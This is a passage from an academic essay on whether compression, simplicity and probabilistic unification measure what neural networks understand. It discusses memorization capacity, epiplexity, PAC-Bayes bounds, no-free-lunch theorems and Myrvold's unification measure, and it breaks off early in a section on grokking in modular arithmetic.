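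Researchers usually subtract the code length of the labels under the final network and attribute the remainder, called the regret, to the network itself. Yang and colleagues partially justify this by proving that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the final parameters, measured against the parameters that the same training procedure would produce from other possible labels. The proof requires the network to give its training labels at least as much probability as someone could give them by working backwards from the final parameters. Nobody can check this condition directly for a realistic network. It fails when the network memorizes so strongly that its parameters nearly identify the labels, a case where the guarantee would be especially useful. In tests on 540 image classifiers, the regret still had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training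 error and error on new images.

The length of a prequential code also depends on how fast the network learns. If a network needs 3,000 pairs before it can do better than chance on new ones, the first 3,000 answers take at least 20,460 bits to encode on average, even if the network eventually learns a rule that can be written in one line.

Qiu and colleagues shorten this description with a teacher network and a student network. The teacher trains on real data. The student generates candidate training examples, and a selection procedure accepts one so that the accepted examples follow the teacher's probabilities. The receiver can generate the same candidates, so the message records only the position of the accepted one. This takes few bits when the two networks agree. For networks with 100 million parameters, the method used a tenth to a hundredth as many bits per token (a character, word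 fragment or pixel) as a prequential code. Larger networks also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy.

This is good evidence that the number of parameters is a poor measure of what a network has learned. But the code describes the student, not the original network. It also never gets shorter when the student forgets something, so it can include information that the final network no longer contains. Comparisons between networks under the same code are more trustworthy than any single code length.

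### Measuring memorization

A related method estimates how much of its training data a network has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count an example as memorized to the extent that access to the trained network allows a shorter description of it. They argue that a model's ability to reproduce a text is not enough, since a model that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may be able to calculate it. They therefore compare the trained network *θ̂* with a reference model *θ*, usually one trained on much more data, and define

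unintended memorization of *x* = *H*(*x* | *θ*) − *H*(*x* | *θ*, *θ̂*),

where *H* is the length of the shortest description of *x* given the models listed. If the reference model already makes the example easy to describe, the trained network gets little blame for storing it. The result depends on the choice of reference model, and in practice Morris and colleagues estimate the description lengths from the probabilities that the models give to the text.

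"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" ruled out generalization by training networks on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so it took 704 bits to describe. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data.

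Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with artificial facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a similar amount in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of an existing language model. These figures are lower limits, because longer or better training might store more information, and the adapter measurement doesn't count sequences the adapter has only partly learned.

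Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorized individual examples until they reached capacity. With still larger datasets, unintended memorization fell and predictions on new text improved. The researchers suggest that a network without enough capacity for every example has to share information between examples, which leads to generalization. This fits the compression view well, but limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that some small transformers learned to divide modulo a prime number without first memorizing the training data, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorize it.

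Song and Ye also provide a fairly direct test of compression on clock arithmetic. They trained networks on half of the possible division problems modulo 113. A list of those 6,328 answers takes about 43,300 bits by their measure, and their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorize the list. The smallest networks that answered both the training problems and new ones almost perfectly had slightly fewer parameters than that, so they apparently learned something shorter than the list. However, this result depends heavily on the storage estimate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the same networks could store the list more than four times over.

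Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that when a domain has many rare kinds of case, a learner may have to memorize examples of them to predict new cases as well as possible. If a collection of bird photographs includes only one picture of a rare species, the learner has no other examples of that species to find a pattern in, and if it discards the picture, it will probably misclassify the next bird of that species. Storing the picture's label doesn't shorten the description of the training data, but it may improve later predictions. A network can therefore memorize rare cases and still have a compact model of the common ones, which is another reason to treat understanding as a matter of degree.

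### Structure that a limited learner can find

A short total description can come from data that are simple or from data that are rich in structure. Finzi and colleagues separate the two with a quantity they call epiplexity. They consider only programs *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X*, and generate samples, within a time limit *T*. Among these, they choose the program *P*\* that minimizes

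|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits needed for the data once the program is known. Epiplexity is the length of *P*\*. The second term, evaluated at *P*\*, measures how much of the data remains unpredictable.

The time limit is there because some data have a short description that no practical learner could discover. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but the output looks random to anyone without the starting value. For a learner with limited computing time, the output is almost entirely unpredictable and has almost no epiplexity. Epiplexity therefore describes what that learner could learn from the output better than Kolmogorov complexity does.

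Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on cellular automata, rows of cells that turn on or off depending on their own state and their neighbours'. One rule produced simple repeating patterns, with little structure and little randomness. Another produced output that the networks could not predict. A third produced a mixture of the two. A network trained on this mixture kept improving, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher. Among natural data, text had more epiplexity than images, in which over 99 percent of the information was unpredictable detail.

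The structure a network learns can be useful on other tasks. In one experiment, networks learned from chess games written either with the moves first or with the final board first. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the board-first order gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first networks were better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at chess puzzles.

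Using epiplexity as a measure of understanding would still be a mistake. In another automaton experiment, a network that predicted a distant future state directly acquired more structure as its computing budget grew. Past a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think the stepwise network had probably found the simple underlying rule. On Freeborn's account, replacing many special patterns with one general rule should normally increase understanding, but here the estimated amount of structure fell. This is consistent with the definition of epiplexity, which describes how much a learner needs to know to predict the data within its time limit, because a learner with a better principle may need to know less.

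### Compressing an accidental cue

A classifier can compress its data well by relying on the wrong features, as in Freeborn's example of one that relies on backgrounds. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, so that a plain list of labels takes 10,000 bits. Most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors, and a classifier that looks only at the background is right 98 percent of the time. If its program takes 1,000 bits, the total description, including the bits needed to correct its errors, is about 2,400 bits. A classifier that recognizes the animals is right 99.9 percent of the time, but its program takes 6,000 bits, for a total of about 6,100. Under the minimum description length principle, the background classifier is better because its total description is shorter.

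This classifier has found a real pattern by Dennett's standard, though the pattern is in how people photograph their pets. The classifier is much shorter than the list and predicts new photographs from the same source very well.

A compressionist can reply that the collection is too narrow. Suppose we add 10,000 photographs that show cats and dogs equally often indoors and outdoors. The background classifier is then right on only 74 percent of the combined collection, and its total description rises to about 17,500 bits, while the animal classifier needs only about 6,200. Adding photographs from the original source alone would also eventually make the animal classifier's total description shorter, at about 38,500 photographs, because the background classifier makes more mistakes and each mistake adds bits.

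The reply works in this example because the cue sometimes fails. If every cat in the original source were indoors and every dog outdoors, the background classifier would make no mistakes, and adding photographs from that source would never make the animal classifier's description shorter than the background classifier's. Only photographs from elsewhere would help, but the formula *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) doesn't specify which data to use, so someone has to decide that the domain includes dogs on sofas. Freeborn's robustness test requires a similar choice, so the compressionist can fairly make it too. Once the domain is fixed, description length can express why the background classifier does worse. But the measure then applies to data the learner may never have had, and a short description of the training data alone is weak evidence that a network has tracked the right property.

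Wilkenfeld faces a related problem. He concedes that someone who finds a quick rule for a string of similar symbols in a proof and memorizes the rest has compressed the proof without understanding it any better. He replies that his account concerns people, who would rarely find such a rule useful for reconstructing a proof. This reply doesn't work for networks, which can exploit regularities that no person would notice or find convenient. An account of understanding in networks therefore needs a requirement, separate from the measure of length, that the description track the right property.

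## Whether a preference for simple models can be justified

Three views distinguish the rule for modular addition from the lookup table by what people call simplicity. In the statistical view, the rule belongs to a small class of functions; in the Bayesian view, its family spreads probability over few sets of answers; and in the compression view, it takes few bits to state. But a classifier that uses only backgrounds can be simple too, so we need a reason to treat simplicity as a sign of understanding. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems justify a preference for simple classes. Recent explanations of deep learning rely instead on a preference for simple functions, which those theorems do not support.

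### From simple classes to simple functions

The classical theorems guarantee that training error will be close to true risk when a model class has low capacity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls the resulting case for simplicity methodological. The reason to prefer a simple class is that it keeps training error informative, and this reason holds even for someone who neither likes simple theories nor believes that the truth is simple.

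*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that "simplicity" is vague and that its relevance to decisions is unclear. The first objection doesn't apply to capacity, which has an exact definition. The second is fairer, because a small class of functions may contain only bad ones.

The guarantee does not cover large networks, which can fit random labels. Researchers have therefore tried to explain generalization by asking which of the many perfectly fitting functions training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in many of these explanations:

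1. Among the functions that fit the data perfectly, training favours some over others, although nobody designed it to.
2. The favoured functions are simple in some sense.
3. Simple functions predict new cases better.

The first step is well supported. For linear models with at least as many weights as training examples, Zhang's team showed that gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. For the second step, Belkin describes choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as "a very pure form of Occam's razor", the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Wilson and Mingard measure simplicity by description length.

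The gap is in the third step. Norm, smoothness and description length are properties of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of them to generalization in the way the classical theorems connect capacity to it. A class of only simple functions will usually be small, because there are few short descriptions, but the guarantee comes from the size of the class, as the family of 113 tables showed. Once a learner can return almost any function, "simple" is only a name for the functions it prefers. Calling this preference Occam's razor presents an assumption about the domain as a general rule of method.

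Every learner needs some assumption about its domain, but this criticism still applies when training error can't reveal a wrong one. The 113 addition rules have low true risk only if the answers come from addition. If they don't, training error will be high because the class is so small. A network that can fit anything has zero training error whether or not its preference for simple models suits the domain.

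### No free lunch

No theorem could show that a preference for simple functions helps in every domain, according to the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts on three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of basing each prediction on the previous days. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all the histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

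Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Researchers often use cross-validation, choosing the method that does best on data held back from training. According to Wolpert, this is no more justified than choosing the method that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving every labelling equal weight in the average is itself an assumption. It makes each unseen label a fair coin toss, however many examples the learner has seen. In the arithmetic task, this is the prior of the lookup table with independent entries. All methods do equally badly because the assumption rules out learning. Wolpert says users of an algorithm must show that the real distribution is different. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must justify his own distribution, and they doubt it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to entire learning problems.

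For any method whose only input is data, there is a domain where it fails and another method succeeds. Many standard methods also take an input, such as a class of functions or a prior, that expresses the user's assumptions about the domain. Theorists can then prove that a method does well relative to those assumptions. For any class of low capacity, for example, minimizing training error probably finds a function close to the best in the class, while maximizing it does not. This justifies the method but not the choice of class, which a sceptic can still question.

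The reply is less useful for deep networks. A network's preference among functions that fit the training data perfectly is a by-product of its design and training, so no user has stated it as an assumption that others could examine.

### Simple in which language?

The assumption that a domain is simple also has no definite meaning until someone chooses a language for describing the domain, as Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1954) shows. An object is *grue* if it is examined before 2100 and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds not examined before 2100.

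Grue seems more complicated than green because our language has no basic word for it, so its definition has to mention a date. A community whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", which swaps green and blue, would instead need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that past data always contain several patterns, which continue in incompatible ways, so the rule "extend the pattern" does not determine what to predict.

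The same problem arises in modular addition. Let *a* ⊕ *b* be *a* + *b* on the 7,661 training pairs and *a* + *b* + 1 on the other 5,108, both modulo 113. This operation fits all the training data and is wrong on every held-back pair. In ordinary notation, addition takes 507 bits, the figure given earlier, and ⊕ takes about 12,900 because its definition must also specify which pairs were in the training set. In a language where ⊕ is a basic operation and addition cannot be defined more briefly than by specifying those pairs, the two lengths are reversed, so a compressionist using that language would choose ⊕.

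Changing the description language can add a constant of about 12,400 bits to the length of a description here, 24 times the length of the addition rule. This constant becomes negligible only when there is enough data.

Counting parameters does not avoid the problem. The sine curves described earlier have only one parameter but infinite VC dimension, so the parameter count hides their flexibility. A function's norm also depends on which quantities we treat as its parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias and needs its own justification.

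### Guarantees for compressible networks

There is a good reply to the example of ⊕. Nobody could have built that operation into a language without already knowing which pairs would be in the training set. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are the prior-based guarantees for individual networks mentioned earlier, and they make use of this, because someone must choose the prior before training. In the version that Wilson recommends, functions with shorter descriptions get more weight. For a function *h* that takes *ℓ* bits to describe and makes no mistakes on *n* training cases, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

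*R*(*h*) ≤ (*ℓ* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*.

For a 507-bit addition rule that fits all 7,661 pairs, the true risk is at most 4.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The theorem does not assume that the world is simple, and it holds for any language chosen in advance, but the choice of language affects how useful the bound is. Suppose someone had guessed a different set of 7,661 pairs and built the corresponding version of ⊕ into the language. The real training data would contradict that operation, and addition would take about 12,900 bits to describe. The bound would then be 1.17, which is uninformative because risk cannot exceed 1.

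Mingard and colleagues also found that a preference for simple functions can provide much of the benefit of a small class. They gave learners 100 of the 128 seven-digit binary strings and allowed them to return only functions up to some maximum complexity. Once this limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further made a learner with no preference steadily worse but made little difference to a network with a strong preference for simple functions.

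In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) applied such bounds to image classifiers. They restricted training to a limited number of random directions, rounded the resulting numbers, and counted the bits needed to store them. For a standard set of images in ten categories, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 58.2 percent, compared with 90 percent for guessing. When they shuffled the pixels, the networks became harder to compress and the guarantee got worse, as expected if the bound reflects structure in the data.

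The 16.6 percent guarantee that Wilson cites for the same images is less impressive than it looks, because it uses a prior that Lotfi and colleagues had already trained on part of the data. They found that simply testing the partly trained network on the remaining data gave a comparable guarantee, and concluded that guarantees based on such priors explain little about generalization.

Later researchers extended the method to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated each document as one training example. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), this gave informative bounds only for compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper counted each token as an example instead, which extended the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *Compute-Optimal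 LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the bound on the gap between training and test performance shrinks as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. Qiu and colleagues have since used their teacher-and-student code, whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters, to obtain bounds that improve with model size.

A tight bound may still give the wrong explanation. *Position* (2025) reports an audit of the 2022 bounds in which the complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set, as we would expect if a network had learned a fixed rule. But the bounds can depend on a compressed substitute for the network that makes many more training errors than the original, so they may mainly measure how good the compression method is. A bound based on marginal likelihood did better in the same audit and correctly ranked three datasets by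 difficulty.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds need a suitable prior, and their objection applies here too. Lotfi and colleagues expect short descriptions to fit real datasets because those datasets have a lot of structure, which is itself an assumption about the problem.

This objection is right about explanation but less convincing about guarantees. Researchers can compress a trained network and measure the result, so they don't have to assume that it is compressible. If the resulting bound on its error is tight, it supports confidence in that network's predictions on new cases from the same source, even if simple domains are rare. The bound does not explain why a short description fitted the data or give any reason to expect one to fit the next domain. It is also tighter for any function with more prior weight, so it favours simple functions only if the chosen prior does.

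### Where the simplicity might come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways of closing the gap. The most ambitious is to claim that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and he treats this as a basic principle of reasoning about physical reality. He accepts that nothing deeper can justify the principle, but thinks we need one like it to explain how induction works.

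Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue from experiments that real datasets and neural networks share a bias toward low complexity. They turned tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. Compression bounds accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, even though neighbouring pixels in these images were not specially related. Language models, including untrained ones, were also more likely to generate sequences with short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems has little relevance in practice.

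This is strong evidence against treating real labels as random, but much weaker evidence for a general law of simplicity. People chose which datasets to collect, and the labels were shown to be compressible using the same kind of networks whose success needs explaining. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to inferring that the world is simple from the success of machine learning, because the world's simplicity was supposed to explain that success.

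Another possibility is that people make the data simple. They decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which unclear cases to discard. These choices can leave patterns that a network then finds, even if nobody put them in by hand. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explains less about language, where developers collect huge amounts of text without arranging it. This explanation is worrying for claims about understanding, because a network with a short description may have learned about the dataset rather than its subject.

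The most modest option is to defend the preference one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that natural images have a specific statistical structure, with correlations among many pixels and patterns that recur at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding it. They attribute this structure to the world, and say it is reflected in the data. It is unclear whether they would call it simplicity.

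*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also supports the local approach. It argues that networks usually prefer simple functions because of their standard activation function, and that this preference is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tables. Goldblum and colleagues' success with tables is consistent with this, because a preference for simplicity can be much better than no preference and still be worse than one designed for the task.

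The local approach has the best support, although it gives up the generality that made Occam's razor attractive. In modular addition, we know that a short rule in ordinary notation gives the right answers, so if a network answers correctly and has a short description, that is good evidence that it has found such a rule. In a domain where we have no reason to expect short rules, a network with a longer description may represent the subject more accurately, and the same test would then count against the one that understands more.

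Freeborn's test for memorization depends less on the choice of language, because it checks whether a description keeps growing with the number of examples. In a large enough domain, a list of stored answers grows in any language, while a fixed rule does not. But ⊕, once defined, is also a fixed rule, so the test can show that a learner has stopped storing answers without showing that it has found addition.

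## Whether probability can express unification

A fixed rule can be short and still be wrong, so many philosophers want a good theory to be more than brief. They want it to unify its subject, bringing many cases under few principles so that evidence about one case bears on the others. Freeborn gives the example of a student who memorizes sums for an arithmetic test. Knowing that 7 + 5 = 12 doesn't help her work out 8 + 5, while a student who has learned to line up the digits and carry can work out both. The memorizer's answers may all be right, but they are unconnected. Probability theory can describe connections between facts exactly, so it may do better with unification than it did with simplicity.

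### Counting facts and counting patterns

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must accept without explanation. For example, the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, replaced three separate assumptions about how gases behave. *Unification* (Votsis, 2015) reviews the objections to this idea, the most damaging of which concerns how to count independent facts. Wesley Salmon pointed out that Newton's law of gravity splits into three laws, one for pairs of astronomical bodies, one for pairs of smaller bodies and one for mixed pairs. Someone could have grounds for accepting each without the others, and nearly any general law splits in the same way.

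Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. On his account, the best explanations derive as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The pattern "God wants *P*, and whatever God wants is the case, therefore *P*" would then explain everything, so Kitcher excluded patterns that work for any statement. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert replied that a theory could avoid this exclusion by restricting God's wishes to the weather. A lookup table for modular addition seems to avoid it in the same way. "Find the row for *a* and *b* and report the entry" is a single pattern that yields all 12,769 answers, and the entries can only be numbers from 0 to 112. Friedman's count gives a better result here, because each entry is a separate fact to accept.

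Votsis thinks that both accounts rightly link unification to evidence, and he defines unification by this link. On his definition, a hypothesis is unified to the extent that confirming one part also supports the others. He calls a hypothesis "monstrous", after Frankenstein's monster, to the extent that its parts lack this connection. One of his examples joins three unrelated claims: that 8497 is not prime, that the moon's far side isn't flat, and that the coronation of Elizabeth I took place on a Sunday. All three are true, but confirming one does not support the others.

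In his formal definition, two parts *A* and *B* of a hypothesis are disconnected if they meet three conditions:

- no consequence of *A* shares a true consequence with any consequence of *B*;
- no consequence of *A* changes the probability of any consequence of *B*;
- no consequence of *A* combines with one of *B* to imply a basic claim that neither implies alone.

The probabilities are objective ones, such as frequencies in the world, so whether two claims are connected doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. This makes the second condition hard to apply in mathematics. The claim that 110 + 5 = 2 modulo 113 could not have been false, so it is unclear what its objective probability could be other than 1.

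### How much one case tells about another

If probabilities are instead reasonable degrees of belief, they can take intermediate values even in arithmetic. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, uses them to measure how much information one fact *p* carries about another fact *q*, given a hypothesis *h*:

*I*(*p*, *q* | *h*) = log₂ [*P*(*q* | *p*, *h*) / *P*(*q* | *h*)].

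The result is in bits. It is zero if *p* makes no difference to *q*, and it is the same in both directions. The degree to which *h* unifies the two facts is the amount by which assuming *h* increases this information:

*U* = *I*(*p*, *q* | *h*) − *I*(*p*, *q*).

Myrvold's main example is the choice between Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy. Mars takes 1.88 years to go around the sky, and about every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. In a basic Earth-centred system, the backward motion comes from an extra circle specific to Mars, so astronomers must measure the two periods separately. In a Sun-centred system, Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, so the first period fixes the second at 1/(1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. Each period then carries a great deal of information about the other.

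He measures the support that facts give a hypothesis by the logarithm of the factor by which they raise its probability. He proves that the support from two facts together equals the sum of the support from each alone, plus *U*. A theory that unifies the facts therefore gains more support from them, even without assuming beforehand that nature is simple or unified.

In modular addition, if the rule belongs to the family *a* + *b* + *k*, one answer determines *k* and raises the probability of the next answer from 1/113 to 1. The first answer therefore carries log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits, of information about the next. If the answers come from a table with independent entries, one answer carries no information about the next. For two facts, Myrvold's *I* is the same quantity as Wojtowicz and DeDeo's co-explanation, which accounted for all of the rule family's advantage over the table.

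The choice of baseline matters when there are more than two answers. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of one in a million for the rule family and gives the rest to the tables. *U* is 6.82 bits for two answers, but only about 20 for all 7,661 training answers. By then the learner is nearly certain of the rules, so the answers carry information about one another whether or not anyone assumes the rule family. Myrvold also compares the information under *h* with the information under its denial, which gives about 52,240 bits. This comparison measures unification better, because *U* cannot exceed 20 bits for a hypothesis that starts at one in a million and that none of the facts supports on its own.

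Even the better measure gives a questionable result for the family of 113 tables, one correct and the rest random. Each answer helps identify the table, and the table fixes every other answer. Over the whole training set, the measure comes to about 6 bits per answer, nearly as much as for the rules. But the entries in each table have nothing in common except that someone put them together.

### Coincidence and common origin

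Marc Lange objected in 2004 that unification is valuable because a theory traces different phenomena to a common origin, and that Myrvold's measure leaves this out. One of his examples is Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in separate packets of energy. A rival hypothesis is that light does not come in packets but, by coincidence, behaves exactly as if it did. Both hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about one another, but Lange thinks the phenomena support Einstein's more.

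*On the Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) replies with an example about coins. Suppose that two reports of ten coin tosses are identical. One hypothesis is that both reports describe the same ten tosses. A second is that they describe two separate coins, and a third is that they describe two separate coins that happened to land the same way every time. Under the first and third hypotheses, one report carries ten bits of information about the other, and both hypotheses gain by a factor of 1,024 relative to the second. But two coins match on all ten tosses only once in 1,024 times, so the third hypothesis should start out 1,024 times less probable than the second. After the evidence, the second and third are equally probable. The coincidence hypothesis is implausible because of its low prior, so the common-origin hypothesis needs no extra credit.

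Two effects can also have a common origin but no mutual information once that origin is assumed. If a disease causes a fever and a rash independently, and a doctor assumes that the patient has the disease, then learning that the patient has a fever doesn't change the probability of a rash.

This is a good defence of Myrvold's claim about evidence, but he also accepts that a common explanation can contribute to deeper understanding. That is a problem for using his measure to represent understanding. The same-tosses hypothesis explains why the reports match and the coincidence hypothesis does not, but both score ten bits. Their priors do not express this difference either. As Myrvold notes, Ptolemy had reason to think a Sun-centred system very improbable, because he believed that physics on Earth ruled out a moving Earth. But how probable he thought the system was did not affect how well it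 would have explained the planets' connection with the Sun.

Lange's later paper, *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, argues against one common strategy for fitting reasoning from explanations into a Bayesian framework. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, work within a Bayesian framework but use a wider range of evidence than Myrvold does. They argue that scientists often do not expect any unified theory to fit data from very different domains, so finding one suggests that the correct theory is unified. If few other unified theories seem possible, the finding also raises the probability of the theory they found. This also explains why conspiracy theories get no credit for tracing many events to a single plot, since people can invent hidden plots freely and it is no surprise that one of them fits.

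The amount of surprise depends on how many unified theories someone could have constructed, much as the value of a perfect fit depends on the capacity of the model class. But Castellani and colleagues also ask when unification makes a theory more credible, without saying what makes a theory unified.

### Fewer adjustable parameters

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that unified theories predict better because they have fewer adjustable parameters, and so are less likely to fit errors in the data. Votsis explains in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* (2016) that they used the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a family of hypotheses will predict new data. In its usual form, the criterion is the natural logarithm of the probability that the family's best-fitting member gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters.

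Suppose one theory says that the Sun attracts all six planets known to Newton by a single force law with an adjustable strength and exponent, and another gives each planet its own strength and exponent. The first theory has two parameters and the second has twelve. The Akaike information criterion therefore favours the second theory only if it makes the data more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first does.

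Myrvold objects that this advantage shrinks as measurements become more numerous and precise. With perfect data, the six separate laws would match the single law and predict the known planets equally well. The single law would still be more unified, because measuring how fast one planet's orbit rotates would reveal the exponent for all six.

Modular addition supports Myrvold here. A lookup table fails because its entries are independent, not because it fits errors, since the training answers contain none. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how well large networks predict.

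### What the measure gives for a trained network

Myrvold's measure works only for a hypothesis that leaves something unspecified. Like co-explanation, it is zero for the rule *a* + *b* once *k* is known. Copernicus and Ptolemy both published systems with all the numbers specified, so Myrvold compares versions of the two systems that leave the periods unspecified.

Training sets a network's parameters, but the trained network doesn't come with a particular outline. A network with fixed parameters that answers one pair at a time gives the same answer to (111, 4) whatever the answer to (110, 5) is. If software converts its scores into probabilities, the probability of any two answers together is the product of their separate probabilities. The measure is therefore zero whether the network has stored its examples or found the rule.

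We could instead apply the measure to the untrained network, using the distribution over functions that random parameters produce. One answer might then carry information about another. But the result would describe the network's design and starting distribution, so it would be the same for every network trained from that starting point, however each turned out. It also wouldn't be a degree of belief that any of the networks holds.

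### The dispute over explaining networks

A similar difficulty arises in a philosophical dispute about explaining neural networks. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that four standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks, however complex. Yunus Prasetya replied in 2022 that they had overlooked Kitcher's account. To explain a network's output, someone must trace millions of parameter values through the computation, and that derivation applies to essentially one network. Each network therefore seems to need its own pattern, unlike the many systems that Newton's mechanics covers with one. Prasetya concluded that networks have no explanation in Kitcher's sense.

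Erasmus and Brunet answered that a derivation outside the most unifying set can still be an explanation, but it gives less understanding. They also pointed out that researchers use the same methods, such as finding which parts of an input affect the output most, to analyze many different networks, and that these methods therefore unify.

Freeborn thinks both sides are wrong to expect one answer for all networks. He thinks Prasetya is right about typical networks, which are patchworks, and Erasmus and Brunet are right that some networks contain simple structure that covers a whole domain. Which kind a network becomes depends mainly on whether there is pressure toward simplicity and a simple regularity to find. He adds that more parameters alone will not produce such structure, because "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork". He presents this as a framework for the dispute and does not claim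 to have resolved it.

Prasetya, Erasmus and Brunet disagree about whether people can explain what a network does. Freeborn's diagnosis addresses a slightly different question, whether the network's own model of its subject is unified. The two questions can have different answers. Anyone can explain a completed lookup table, since every output comes from reading off a row, but the table is as fragmented as a model can be.

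Freeborn also borrows Votsis's word "monstrous" for a network that has memorized its examples, because the data behind each response support only that response. But Votsis's definition applies to claims, and whether two claims support each other depends on facts about the world. The completed table and the rule *a* + *b* amount to exactly the same 12,769 claims, so the definition cannot distinguish them. To distinguish them, Freeborn needs a connection between the parts of the network that produce the claims.

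### Teaching a network one more case

We can look for such a connection by teaching a network one more case and seeing how its other answers change. This test is inferred from the ideas of Votsis and Myrvold, but neither proposed it. Suppose a lookup table and a learner that stores an adjustable *k* give the same answers, and both are then taught that 110 + 5 is 3. The lookup table changes only that entry, while the other learner changes *k* from 0 to 1, which moves every other answer up by one. The test therefore distinguishes learners that error rates cannot.

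For a network, let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability it gives to answer *y* for input *x*. After one small step of gradient descent on that example, with step size *η*, the change in the logarithm of the probability of answer *y*′ for another input *x*′ is approximately

*η* ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*) · ∇log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′).

Each ∇ term lists how much the logarithm changes with each parameter. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is positive when the changes that help with one case also help with the other. Like Myrvold's measure, it stays the same when the two cases are swapped.

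When one answer changes, the others must change in the right way to suggest unification, because even a program that gives the same answer to every question passes a change on to all of them. Assessors therefore need to know how the cases in the domain are related. Once a network is certain of the correct answers, teaching it another correct one changes almost nothing, so assessors have to teach it a false one, as in the example. But a good learner that has seen thousands of correct sums might reasonably treat "110 + 5 is 3" as a mistake and leave its other answers alone. So a change that spreads correctly is some evidence of unification, but a change that does not spread is only weak evidence against it.

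The test also doesn't measure probability. A Bayesian who learns two facts reaches the same beliefs in either order, but a network's answers can depend on the order of two training examples. The size of the effect depends on the training procedure and on which parameters the two examples share, so it depends on the network's mechanism.

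## From memorizing to a rule: the modular addition experiments

How one new example changes a network's other answers depends on the network's mechanism, which is unknown for most networks. Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic are an exception. Some of them first memorize their training pairs and learn a general rule only much later, so we can check which descriptions of the network reflect this shift.

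### The late jump

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the division problems modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out problems barely improved for about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Power and colleagues named this late generalization grokking.

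The delay depended on the amount of training data. In a task of combining permutations of five objects, the network needed roughly a quarter of the full table to learn the rest. Near that limit, removing 1 percent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-back problems tended to rise together.

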